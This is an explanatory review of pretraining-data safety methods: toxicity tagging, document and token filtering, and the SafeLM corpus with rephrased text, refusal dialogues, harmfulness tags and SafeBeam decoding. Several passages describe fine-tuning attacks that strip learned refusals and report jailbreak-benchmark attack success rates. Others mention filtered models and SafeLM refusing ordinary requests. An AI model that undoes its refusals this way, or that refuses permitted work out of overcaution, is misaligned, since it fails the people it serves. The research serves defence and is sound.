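Prabhumoye and colleagues had already tested tagged pretraining in models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters. They measured the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a *RealToxicityPrompts* prompt would be toxic. In the largest model, this was 35% with ordinary pretraining and 28% with filtering. It was 11% with INST, their labels in words, when the prompt also contained the non-toxic label. INST therefore cut the probability by about 70% from ordinary pretraining, compared with 60% to 64% in the smaller models, so the method did not weaken with size.

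Their filter gave a fairer comparison than the one in Korbak's experiment. It used the same 2,000-token samples as the labels and removed the 4% that scored 0.5 or above, and they replaced these with non-toxic samples so that every model trained on the same amount of text. Filtering this way barely reduced accuracy on five standard language tasks (64.8% at the largest size, against 64.9% for the ordinary model). Stricter filters reduced toxicity more. In a 357-million-parameter model, filtering reduced toxicity by 18.5% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 36.8% at 0.35, but INST with its label reduced it by 59.3%.

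However, labelling beat filtering only when the prompt included the label. Without it, the largest INST model produced toxic text for 30% of prompts, slightly more than the filtered model's 28%, and the pattern was the same for the smaller models. Unlike filtering, labelling therefore relies on whoever controls the prompt to add the label.

MEDA's numerical labels cut the smallest model's toxicity by 60%, about the same as INST, when Prabhumoye and colleagues put them on 90% of the clearly harmless samples instead of 50%. They still preferred the 50% version because the 90% version did worse on average across all their tasks, including tests of whether the model can recognise offensive text.

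They also compared INST with published results for two other methods on models of the same size. SGEAT fine-tunes a model on non-toxic text that the model has generated itself. It reduced the probability of toxic text by 38%, compared with 60% for INST, and slightly lowered accuracy on the standard tasks, while INST slightly raised it. DExperts uses two helper models to adjust each word as the main model writes, without changing the main model. It reduced toxicity more than INST did (69.5% against 63.5%), but lowered accuracy by 15%, compared with 1.3% for INST. These comparisons are rough because the baselines differed between studies and Perspective API, which scored the toxicity, changes over time. Still, they agree with Korbak's result that fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining removes less toxicity than labelling during it.

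Later researchers have used MEDA and INST as baselines, but not always in their original form. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes MEDA as attaching the exact toxicity score to each sentence. The original MEDA used much longer samples and two fixed values, because fixed values had worked far better than exact scores. A baseline that follows the later description might therefore make MEDA look weaker than it is.

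Gao and colleagues labeled their training text with web addresses and didn't use Detoxify in training, so their results are a useful check on the problem of using one classifier for both training and evaluation. They trained each model only once, but the several-fold drop in toxic text with Wikipedia's address can't be the result of training on Detoxify's own labels.

Their experiments also provide evidence on whether a model is less capable in its "bad" mode, a question Korbak's team did not answer. When Gao and colleagues started the prompt with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, accuracy on four question-answering tests fell by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. With the address of a trivia site, it rose by 1.1 to 6.2 points. A label for undesirable text thus seems to make a model only slightly less capable.

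### From small experiments to production

At least one large commercial model, Google's PaLM 2, used the method. Google's 2023 report on the model describes control tokens for toxicity, and Korbak and colleagues cite it as follow-up work that got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, notes that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API but did not report the threshold or the length of text it scored. It adds that Google gave too little detail on the control tokens for anyone to reproduce the method.

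The compute needed for tagging is probably not the main obstacle to wider use. A developer has to run a classifier over the whole corpus, but the classifier can be much smaller than the model being trained, and its scores can be reused across training runs. Changing the definition of "bad" is harder, because the developer has to pretrain again, whereas fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the time.

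The 2023 experiments tested base models, which continue text, and measured harm mostly as rude or hateful language. A chat model that politely explains how to do something dangerous would have scored well on their toxicity tests. Gao and colleagues also did not study how their labels interact with post-training. Maini and colleagues addressed both gaps with SafeLM, which has about 14 times as many parameters as Korbak's models. They tagged text for harmfulness in general, combined the tags with filtered, rephrased and refusal data, and tested the model on harmful requests as well as toxic language.

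## Why not simply remove the harmful text?

Filtering is the simplest of the four methods, and most leading laboratories already use some form of it, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It works well for keeping a model from learning dangerous knowledge, such as the biology behind a weapon, but much less well for changing how a model behaves, for example by making it less abusive or more inclined to refuse.

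### From word lists to classifiers

The crudest filter is a list of words. C4, a large web corpus from 2019, excluded every page that contained any entry on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad" words. A word list takes almost no compute to run, but it ignores context, so it can remove a page of sex education along with pornography. Developers can also use a list of web addresses to drop everything from websites already known to be bad. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that both kinds of list can accidentally discard a large amount of data.

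A learned classifier scores the text as a whole. Better classifiers cost more to run, which matters when the corpus has trillions of tokens. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate method was to give a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written definition of the harm and ask it to flag violations. This was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that was almost as accurate.

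But they had measured accuracy on synthetic documents, and real web pages were different. When the large model checked what the small one flagged, a language model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge test than one trained without any filter. A classifier's score on test documents is evidently a poor guide to how well it will filter the web.

Developers can reduce the computation needed for filtering by running a simple filter first and a more demanding one only on the documents it flags. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) started with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of the documents in their corpus contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier can then check the rest, which in their case took less than 1% of the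 computation needed for training.

### Where to set the threshold

The developer also has to decide how high a score is too high. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful documents removed}}{\text{all harmful documents}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}$$

Lowering the classifier's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, sometimes sharply. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 documents in a million are harmful, and that at some threshold the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The filter removes 9,000 harmful documents and 19,800 harmless ones, so its precision is only 31%. At a lower threshold, the classifier might catch 99% of the harmful documents and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Only 100 harmful documents would then get through instead of 1,000,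 but the filter would remove 99,000 harmless ones.

Filtering thresholds are hard to compare unless developers also report how much text they removed. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 with Perspective API at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) also filtered C4 with Perspective API, but kept only 76% of the data at a much more lenient threshold of 0.5. This is probably partly because they used a version of C4 without the word-list filter. They may also have scored long documents differently.

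### What developers filter now

Recent technical reports describe fairly narrow safety filters. For GPT-4, OpenAI combined a dictionary with a classifier to find pornographic text, according to the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024). *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model for businesses, describes first removing websites known for sexual content or the sexual exploitation of children, then using a classifier to remove low-quality text, including sexual content that the first step missed.

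Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Reflection AI filtered out sexual and similar content, removed or redacted sensitive personal data, and deleted duplicates so that the model would memorise less. The company leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Beam's refusals come from post-training. In the company's own tests, the post-trained model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Beam's parameters are public, so anyone can fine-tune it, which may weaken those refusals.

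Reflection AI also reports that the usual rules for removing low-quality web pages would have deleted 80% to 88% of the technical web text in its final mixture, or about 1.8 trillion tokens, because mathematics and code don't look like ordinary prose. The company therefore sorted pages by subject first and set separate filters for each. A safety filter with a single threshold for medicine, fiction and forum posts could easily remove useful text in the same way.

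### Keeping a model ignorant

The best evidence for filtering comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted a model that lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons even after someone tampers with it. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To avoid working with dangerous material, they used a proxy, the public multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio, which covers biology related to such weapons but harmless in itself.

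The strong filter removed every document with two or more terms from the list, which came to 8.4% of the main pretraining corpus and 9.4% of the specialised text used in the final phase. The weak filter differed only in the final phase, where the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and the filter removed 5.0% of that text. Both filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

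When the filtered models weren't given a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when they relate to the forbidden subject. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, it suppressed knowledge of that subject slightly better than filtering did.

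The difference appeared with further training. Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training methods withstood. Refusals can wear off after far less training. A chat model that stops refusing still has the harmful knowledge, but a filtered model has to be taught it.

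O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives, because someone able to run 10,000 training steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, but they leave open how much effort a determined group would need.

Filtering gives no protection when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A model with a search tool may look up what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. No combination worked when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstracts.

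Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents. On WMDP questions about weapons of mass destruction, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They express this as the share of the advantage over guessing that the model lost:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

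At this threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove, and filtering left two thirds of that advantage. One likely reason O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect is that they deliberately removed too much, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that caused no significant loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge, but they note that tagging, unlike filtering, would leave it in the model.

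### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both studies removed whole documents, but harmful knowledge often appears in only a few sentences of an otherwise harmless page. Models can learn from such short passages. For example, GPT-2 picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in its English training text. To catch every harmful passage, a document filter has to discard a lot of harmless text.

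Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep models ignorant of it without harming related subjects such as biology. In their simpler version, the model reads every token, but the flagged ones don't count towards the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, so the model is not directly trained to predict medical text. The stricter version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

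For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering. Rathi and Radford also measured how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do as badly on medical text as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about a seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the model with token removal, or about a thirtieth of that used with document filtering. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, because filters inevitably miss some text and one might expect larger models to learn more from it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this could still happen at sizes they did not test.

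After pretraining, the researchers also fine-tuned the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that a model can learn to refuse requests about a harmful subject without understanding it, because it only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. Linear probes support this explanation. They separated medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. A filtered model may therefore be able to detect that a question is unfamiliar without being able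 to identify its subject well.

The method depends on good labels, and even a few random labelling errors weakened the filter considerably. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, though it also reduces the model's general ability somewhat. A larger classifier trained on the labels of a much smaller one outperformed it at judging tokens, but not at judging documents. This is the same weak-to-strong effect that Burns and colleagues found in GPT-4.

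### Changing how a model behaves

The case for filtering is weaker when the target is toxic language. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text, then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. Stricter toxicity filters made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. They hurt question answering too, on subjects that had nothing to do with toxicity:

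| Toxicity threshold | Training text kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The filtered models probably did worse mainly because toxicity filters remove good writing. In C4, documents that scored as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as average, and in another corpus, books had both the most toxic content and some of the highest quality scores. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse simply because they had less text, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a filter for low-quality text that kept 73% of the data improved question answering by 1.2%. Prabhumoye and colleagues saw almost no loss in performance with a milder filter that replaced what it removed.

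When Longpre and colleagues did the opposite and removed the least toxic documents, the resulting models were the best at recognising toxicity. Other researchers have since added toxic text on purpose. A developer who wants a model to moderate comments or notice abusive requests therefore has a reason to keep some of the text a filter would remove.

Filtering the training data also leaves a good deal of toxicity behind. When Welbl and colleagues gave their models toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 87% for the model trained on all of C4 and 41% for the one trained on the cleanest 22%. The chance was 31% when the model trained on all of C4 wrote up to four continuations and a separate classifier chose among them, and 8% when both methods were used. Human raters agreed that such methods reduced toxicity, but after strong reductions they often disagreed with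 the remaining high automatic toxicity scores, so some of the leftover toxicity was probably false positives.

More recent work has found the same contrast between knowledge and behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models of Maini and colleagues and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Maini and colleagues had already found that training only on safe text could raise the attack success rate, and *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on no unsafe pictures still produced them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

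O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because scientific facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. A model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct them. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge. An insult is mostly ordinary words in an ordinary sentence, so a model that writes fluent English can already produce one. O'Brien and colleagues present this explanation as speculation, but it fits Rathi and Radford's results. Rathi and Radford's method works by making a subject unfamiliar to the model, and deleting a few documents won't make rudeness unfamiliar.

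### Whose writing the filter removes

Toxicity classifiers also make more mistakes on text by and about some groups of people. Words such as "gay" appear often in abusive comments, so classifiers tend to score harmless text containing them as toxic. They also give African-American English higher scores on average. If a developer filters with such a classifier, the model is trained on less text by and about these groups. Welbl and colleagues found that their methods for reducing toxicity made models worse at modelling both kinds of text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same problem with methods such as fine-tuning on non-toxic text. Models became worse at understanding and continuing African-American English, which may push its speakers to change how they write to get good answers.

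The filters are still biased. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four common pretraining filters, including the word list from C4, on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans, while the two learned classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of those sentences. A gap that large suggests the word list was matching particular words near these mentions. Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

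Two student annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. This probably exaggerates the error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and the two students disagreed with each other on 15% of cases. The filters also missed some unsafe sentences. Of the 257,210 that none of them flagged, three newer models for checking chatbot conversations each marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, often for reasons such as privacy that the filters were never meant to cover. Stranisci and colleagues did not train models on the filtered text, so the 2021 studies are still more direct evidence of how these errors affect a model.

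## How is a safety-curated corpus built?

Filtering works less well on behaviour than on knowledge, so Maini and colleagues used it only as a starting point for SafeLM. They scored web documents for harm, left the harmless ones as they were, and had a language model rewrite the rest as educational text, refusals or moral lessons. They compare this to how children usually learn about violence or injustice, at home or in a classroom, where an adult can explain it.

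### Scoring a document for harm

The raw material is mostly FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages that another classifier had already selected for educational value, so it is fairly mild to begin with. In a held-out sample of about 3,000 pages, 85% got the best possible score.

The scale runs from 0 to 5, and the score determines what happens to the page:

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
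|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | Kept as it is |
| 1 | Mild swearing, casual mentions of alcohol | Rephrased |
| 2 | Minor insults, amateur medical or legal advice | Rephrased |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, non-graphic sexual content | Rephrased |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed advice that could cause harm | Turned into a refusal and a moral lesson |
| 5 | Threats, hate speech, promotion of illegal acts | Turned into a refusal and a moral lesson |

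A language model reads the page and a written version of this scale, picks the highest score that applies, and gives a short reason such as "financial advice". Maini and colleagues found that asking for a reason improved the scoring. The scale measures suitability for a general audience as much as danger, so an unkind joke and legal advice from an untrained person can both score 2.

An invented blog post that recommends beetroot juice for headaches and jokes that doctors only want your money should score 2, because it contains mild medical advice without a disclaimer. The forum post from the first section, also invented, urges readers to harass a colleague. It should score 5, because it is a call to action against a person.

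Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, score a sample of pages for harmfulness, and they treated its scores as the correct answers. They scored the whole corpus with two cheaper tools. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model, using the same written scale. The other was a classifier built on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. This classifier has 137 million parameters and reads only 512 tokens at a time, so they split longer pages into chunks and used the highest chunk score. As a result, longer pages have more chances to be scored as harmful by mistake.

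A classifier trained only on mild web pages would get few examples of severe harm, so Maini and colleagues mixed 30,000 FineWeb pages with 9,000 toxic texts. They took 3,000 each from the forum 4chan, a collection of toxic online comments, and a dataset of machine-written hate speech. Locus Lab's *safety_data*, a public dataset from the same group, has one file for each of the four sources.

Each page's final score is the higher of the two. Maini and colleagues' published counts for the held-out sample show why they did this. GPT-4o-mini scored 453 of these pages at least 1 and the other 2,548 at 0.

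| Scorer | Harmful pages missed (of 453) | Harmless pages flagged (of 2,548) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | 102 | 191 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 48 | 621 |
| Higher of the two | 22 | 671 |

The two tools miss different pages, so keeping the higher of their two scores cuts the misses to about 5%. Older tools did far worse on this test. A profanity checker used to filter the Pile caught 3% of the harmful pages, and Llama Guard 3, a model for moderating chatbot conversations, caught 10%. However, neither was designed for a scale on which a mild swear word counts as harmful.

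About 60% of the pages that the combined score flagged were harmless, according to GPT-4o-mini. Maini and colleagues accepted these false alarms because they cared most about keeping harmful text out of the "safe" set. False alarms do little damage in the rewriting step, where they only make harmless pages slightly preachy. They matter more for tagging, because the tag then marks a lot of harmless text.

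Some of the scoring mistakes were odd. Llama 3.1 8B, tested as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because it opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. A small version of Qwen gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, with "illegal activity" as the stated reason.

The published counts also contain an error at the upper end of the scale. They include 101 harmless pages with a combined score of 3 or more. The combined score is the higher of the two scores, and the embedding classifier gave 3 or more to only 32 harmless pages and Qwen to 20, so the total can't exceed 52. The error may be only in the figure, but it makes it hard to tell how many harmless pages were put in the group meant for the worst material.

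The paper is also inconsistent about which model did the labelling. In the abstract of the April 2025 version, Maini and colleagues credit GPT-4 with labelling 10,000 examples. Later they call those examples "expert-annotated" and name Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer, while their detailed account names GPT-4o-mini and Qwen and explains that the Llama models exaggerated the harm in harmless pages. The abstract of the NeurIPS version mentions only "a safety classifier". The detailed account is probably correct, because Sam and colleagues, who all worked on the original paper, also name GPT-4o-mini. Anyone reusing the released classifier will be using a larger embedding model than the one Maini and colleagues used for the corpus.

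### Rewriting the mild and the severe

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. For each page, the software picked one of several formats at random, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a talk, a script for a teacher, or a conversation between a parent and a child. Maini and colleagues mention twelve prompts but print seven. The result is SafeWeb, a dataset of more than 100 billion tokens. (Elsewhere in the paper they mention 300 billion tokens of synthetic data, without explaining the difference.)

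All the formats are aimed at middle-school students, and most share the same rules. The rewritten text must keep the main ideas of the original, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and contain no sentence that would be harmful if read in isolation. The last rule matters because a model could learn to produce a paragraph without the disclaimer that made it safe.

The beetroot post might become a podcast in which the host explains that some people drink beetroot juice for headaches, that a blog can't replace a doctor, and that it's a good idea to ask an adult before trying a remedy. The rewrite would either drop the joke about doctors or turn it into a short explanation of why distrust of doctors can be harmful.

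Maini and colleagues tried several prompts before finding ones that worked. When they asked for a summary with a note about sensitive themes, the model left out important details. When they asked it to highlight the educational context, the text was sometimes too long and still incomplete. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students worked best. They also had GPT-4o write model answers and suggest changes to the prompts.

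Even so, rewriting probably loses some information. The paper's example begins with the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which describes the victims and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a postcard "from a long time ago". The printed excerpt explains what a lynching is and connects it to racism but leaves out the date, the place and the souvenir trade, though the full version may mention them later. A model with eight billion parameters can also introduce errors, and nobody could check 100 billion tokens by hand.

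A language model turns each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request based on the page and an assistant declines it. Llama-style rephrasing would have to keep the page's main ideas, which are often what makes the worst pages harmful. In the dialogue, the assistant has to acknowledge the request without judging the person, decline clearly, explain briefly what is wrong with the request, and suggest an alternative where one exists. Maini and colleagues call this dataset RefuseWeb.

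The forum post about the colleague might become a dialogue in which someone asks for help organising a campaign of insulting messages. The other speaker declines, explains that coordinated insults can do lasting damage, and suggests talking to a manager about the underlying conflict. The software also replaces the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or roles, such as a student and a teacher. Maini and colleagues did this for variety, but it may also help the model refuse in settings that don't look like a chat window.

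In the last step, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites the dialogues as articles for a dataset called Moral Education. The article about the forum post would have headings and a third-person style, like a page from a school website, and would explain why people join in with harassment and what it does to the victim. A base model learns to continue both web pages and dialogues, which are very different kinds of text, so a model that had seen refusals only in dialogues might not apply the same principle when it writes an essay.

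### Tagging the original text

Tagging uses the original harmful text rather than a rewritten version. In each page that scores as unsafe, Maini and colleagues insert a harmfulness tag before every word except the first with a fixed probability. They set this probability so that the tags make up about 5% of the text's length, after also trying 3% and 10%. The tag is a special token that reads "potentially unsafe content", and it never appears in text that scored as safe.

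A 200-word forum post would thus get about ten tags at random positions. The first tag comes after about 20 words on average, and a 20-word post has a 38% chance of getting none. The model therefore also gets some practice at continuing the openings of harmful texts without a preceding tag.

Korbak and colleagues' models also learned to predict their control tokens, but only at the start of each segment, whereas the harmfulness tag can come after any word. Sam and colleagues point out that training treats the tag as ordinary text, so the loss function stays the same and the model has to predict the tag like any other token. To predict it well, the model has to keep track of whether the text so far looks harmful.

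With tags on 5% of the positions in harmful text and none in safe text, the best possible prediction is easy to work out:

$$p(\text{tag} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The probability of a tag should be close to zero in a bread recipe, about 2.5% in a text that has an even chance of being harmful, and about 5% in an obvious tirade. A developer can therefore use the tag's next-token probability as a running estimate of harm, without training a separate classifier. "Harmful" here means whatever the two scorers flagged. If every page that scored 1 or more got tags, most tagged pages would be harmless by GPT-4o-mini's standard, and the estimate would be less reliable.

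The formula also implies that the method could weaken on long texts. Harmful training text is full of tags, so the absence of tags is evidence that a text is safe. After 60 words without a tag, an ideal model would divide the odds of harm by about 22 (because $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). Obvious harm would still outweigh this evidence, but a borderline text would look safer the longer it went on. Comparing untagged texts of the same length largely avoids the problem because the odds for each are divided by the same amount.

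### SafeBeam

SafeBeam uses the tag in this way. It is a modification of beam search, a standard way of generating text in which the software keeps several partial continuations ("beams") and extends them in parallel, instead of committing to one word at a time. If $k$ is the number of beams, each step of SafeBeam works as follows:

1. For each beam, find the most probable next tokens and add each of them to make a new candidate.
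2. Compute the overall probability of each candidate.
3. For each candidate, compute the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
4. Drop the half of the candidates for which the tag is most probable.
5. Keep the $k$ most probable of the remaining candidates and start again.

When the text is long enough, the software returns the most probable beam. The tag itself doesn't have to appear anywhere in the output.

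Suppose that the text to be continued is "My colleague keeps taking credit for my work, so I will". There are two beams, one that continues with "make" (probability 0.4) and one with "ask" (0.3). Each has two likely next words, so there are four candidates. The numbers are invented:

| Candidate | Overall probability | Probability of a tag next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| make him | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 2.0% | Dropped |
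| ask him | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.1% | Kept |
| make everyone | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 1.5% | Dropped |
| ask our | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.2% | Kept |

Ordinary beam search would keep the two most probable candidates, "make him" and "ask him". SafeBeam first drops the two candidates with the highest harmfulness-tag probabilities. "Make him" was the most probable continuation, but in the model's training data it more often led to something harmful, such as "make him pay".

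SafeBeam always drops half the candidates, however risky they are. If all four were harmless, with tag probabilities between 0.01% and 0.02%, it would still discard two based on what is probably noise, and the text might get slightly worse. If all four were harmful, it would keep two. An absolute threshold would avoid both problems, but it would need well-calibrated tag probabilities, which the false alarms in the scoring make less likely. Sam and colleagues did use one absolute rule in their helpfulness tests, stopping generation if the model produced the tag. They suggest that a developer could then show the user a standard refusal.

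The method also takes more computation than ordinary beam search, because the model has to process every candidate to find its tag probability, not only the candidates that survive. With ten possible next tokens per beam, each step takes about ten times as much computation. In their safety tests, Sam and colleagues used ten beams and generated 256 tokens.

SafeBeam, like the labels in earlier studies, depends on the person running the model to use it, whereas the rewritten data affects the model's behaviour however the model is run.

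### Training SafeLM

Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM with the same architecture, settings and types of data as SmolLM2, a series of small open models from Hugging Face. Besides FineWeb-Edu, the corpus includes programming questions from Stack Overflow, mathematical web pages and synthetic textbooks. SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to Locus Lab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, the download page for the post-trained model. Each update used 1,024 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 286,000 updates.

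The public model is probably the version without harmfulness tags. Its page lists scoring, rephrasing and refusal training but not the tag, and its file name mentions only rephrasing, refusals and moral education. SafeBeam relies on the tag, so it would not work on a model trained without it. Maini and colleagues also released RefuseWeb, Moral Education, the classifier and their tests for base models, but their project website lists the training code as still to come.

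For post-training, they fine-tuned every model, including the one with standard pretraining, on about 200,000 ordinary chatbot conversations and two public safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Because all the models got this safety training, any difference between the finished models should come from pretraining rather than from one of them never having learned to refuse. Models with tags in their pretraining data also got a small extra share (10%) of tagged examples at this stage, so that they would not forget what the tag means.

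### A report card for training data

Developers routinely publish safety tests of their models but rarely of their training data. Maini and colleagues propose that every new pretraining dataset come with a data safety report card. The card would contain the distribution of the 0-to-5 scores in a sample of the data and the frequency of harmful phrases per million tokens in 14 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and elections. The researchers adapted the categories from existing lists, mainly one by the industry consortium MLCommons, and wrote about 50 phrases for each. The search tool Infini-gram can count these phrases quickly even in very large datasets.

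In their own data, pages with lower scores contained fewer of the phrases, and rephrasing made the phrases much less common. They add that the phrases should not disappear entirely, because a text that explains why something is harmful has to mention it.

The phrase counts are a crude measure, however. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline" and "give up", and the list for weapons includes "nuclear fission", so a page with a crisis line's number or a physics textbook would raise a dataset's harm count. The counts also don't distinguish a threat from a news report about one, so a corpus of court reporting might look worse than a forum full of insults that use none of the listed phrases. The distribution of scores takes context into account, but it is still affected by the classifier's false alarms. The report card is probably most useful for comparing two datasets if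 the same classifier has scored both, since its false alarms would then affect them similarly.

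## Which parts of the curated corpus reduce harmful answers, and at what cost?

Rephrased text, refusal dialogues and moral lessons each made SafeLM less likely to comply with harmful requests after later fine-tuning. The harmfulness tag reduced compliance much further when Maini and colleagues also used SafeBeam, but probably did little without it. The safety data barely lowered scores on standard benchmarks, though the comparison was with a weak baseline. Other researchers have found that SafeLM refuses some ordinary requests.

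### Three stages of testing

Maini and colleagues tested their models right after pretraining, after safety fine-tuning, and then after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In the first test, they gave each base model the openings of harmful texts to finish. The standard model complied with 44% of the prompts and the safety-pretrained model with 11%.

Tests at the other two stages used four public sets of harmful requests (HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench). After safety fine-tuning, all the models had attack success rates near zero. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the rate was 38.8% for the standard model and 8.4% for SafeLM.

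The abstract reports that compliance with harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks fell "from 38.8% to 8.4%", but omits that both figures come from models already fine-tuned on mathematics. The result therefore shows how well refusals last through further training. A standard model with ordinary safety training complies with over a third of harmful requests only after that fine-tuning.

Maini and colleagues write that the mathematics nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate to 38.8%, but that implies a starting rate of about 10%, which is not near zero. If the standard model did start at about 10%, its safety fine-tuning had not fully worked, and the mathematics did less damage than they suggest.

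The rates also vary widely between studies. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same text-completion test to its own standard base model, also with 1.7 billion parameters, which complied with 9.9% of the prompts rather than 44%. That model had trained on a sixth as much text, and the study may have used a different judge. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more informative than comparisons between studies.

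### Adding one kind of data at a time

To find out which data mattered, Maini and colleagues pretrained a series of models, adding one ingredient at a time, and measured each model's attack success rate after the same safety fine-tuning and mathematics:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
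| Plus rephrased pages (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues (scores 4 and 5) | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus Moral Education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus harmfulness tags, run with SafeBeam | about 8% | about −12 |

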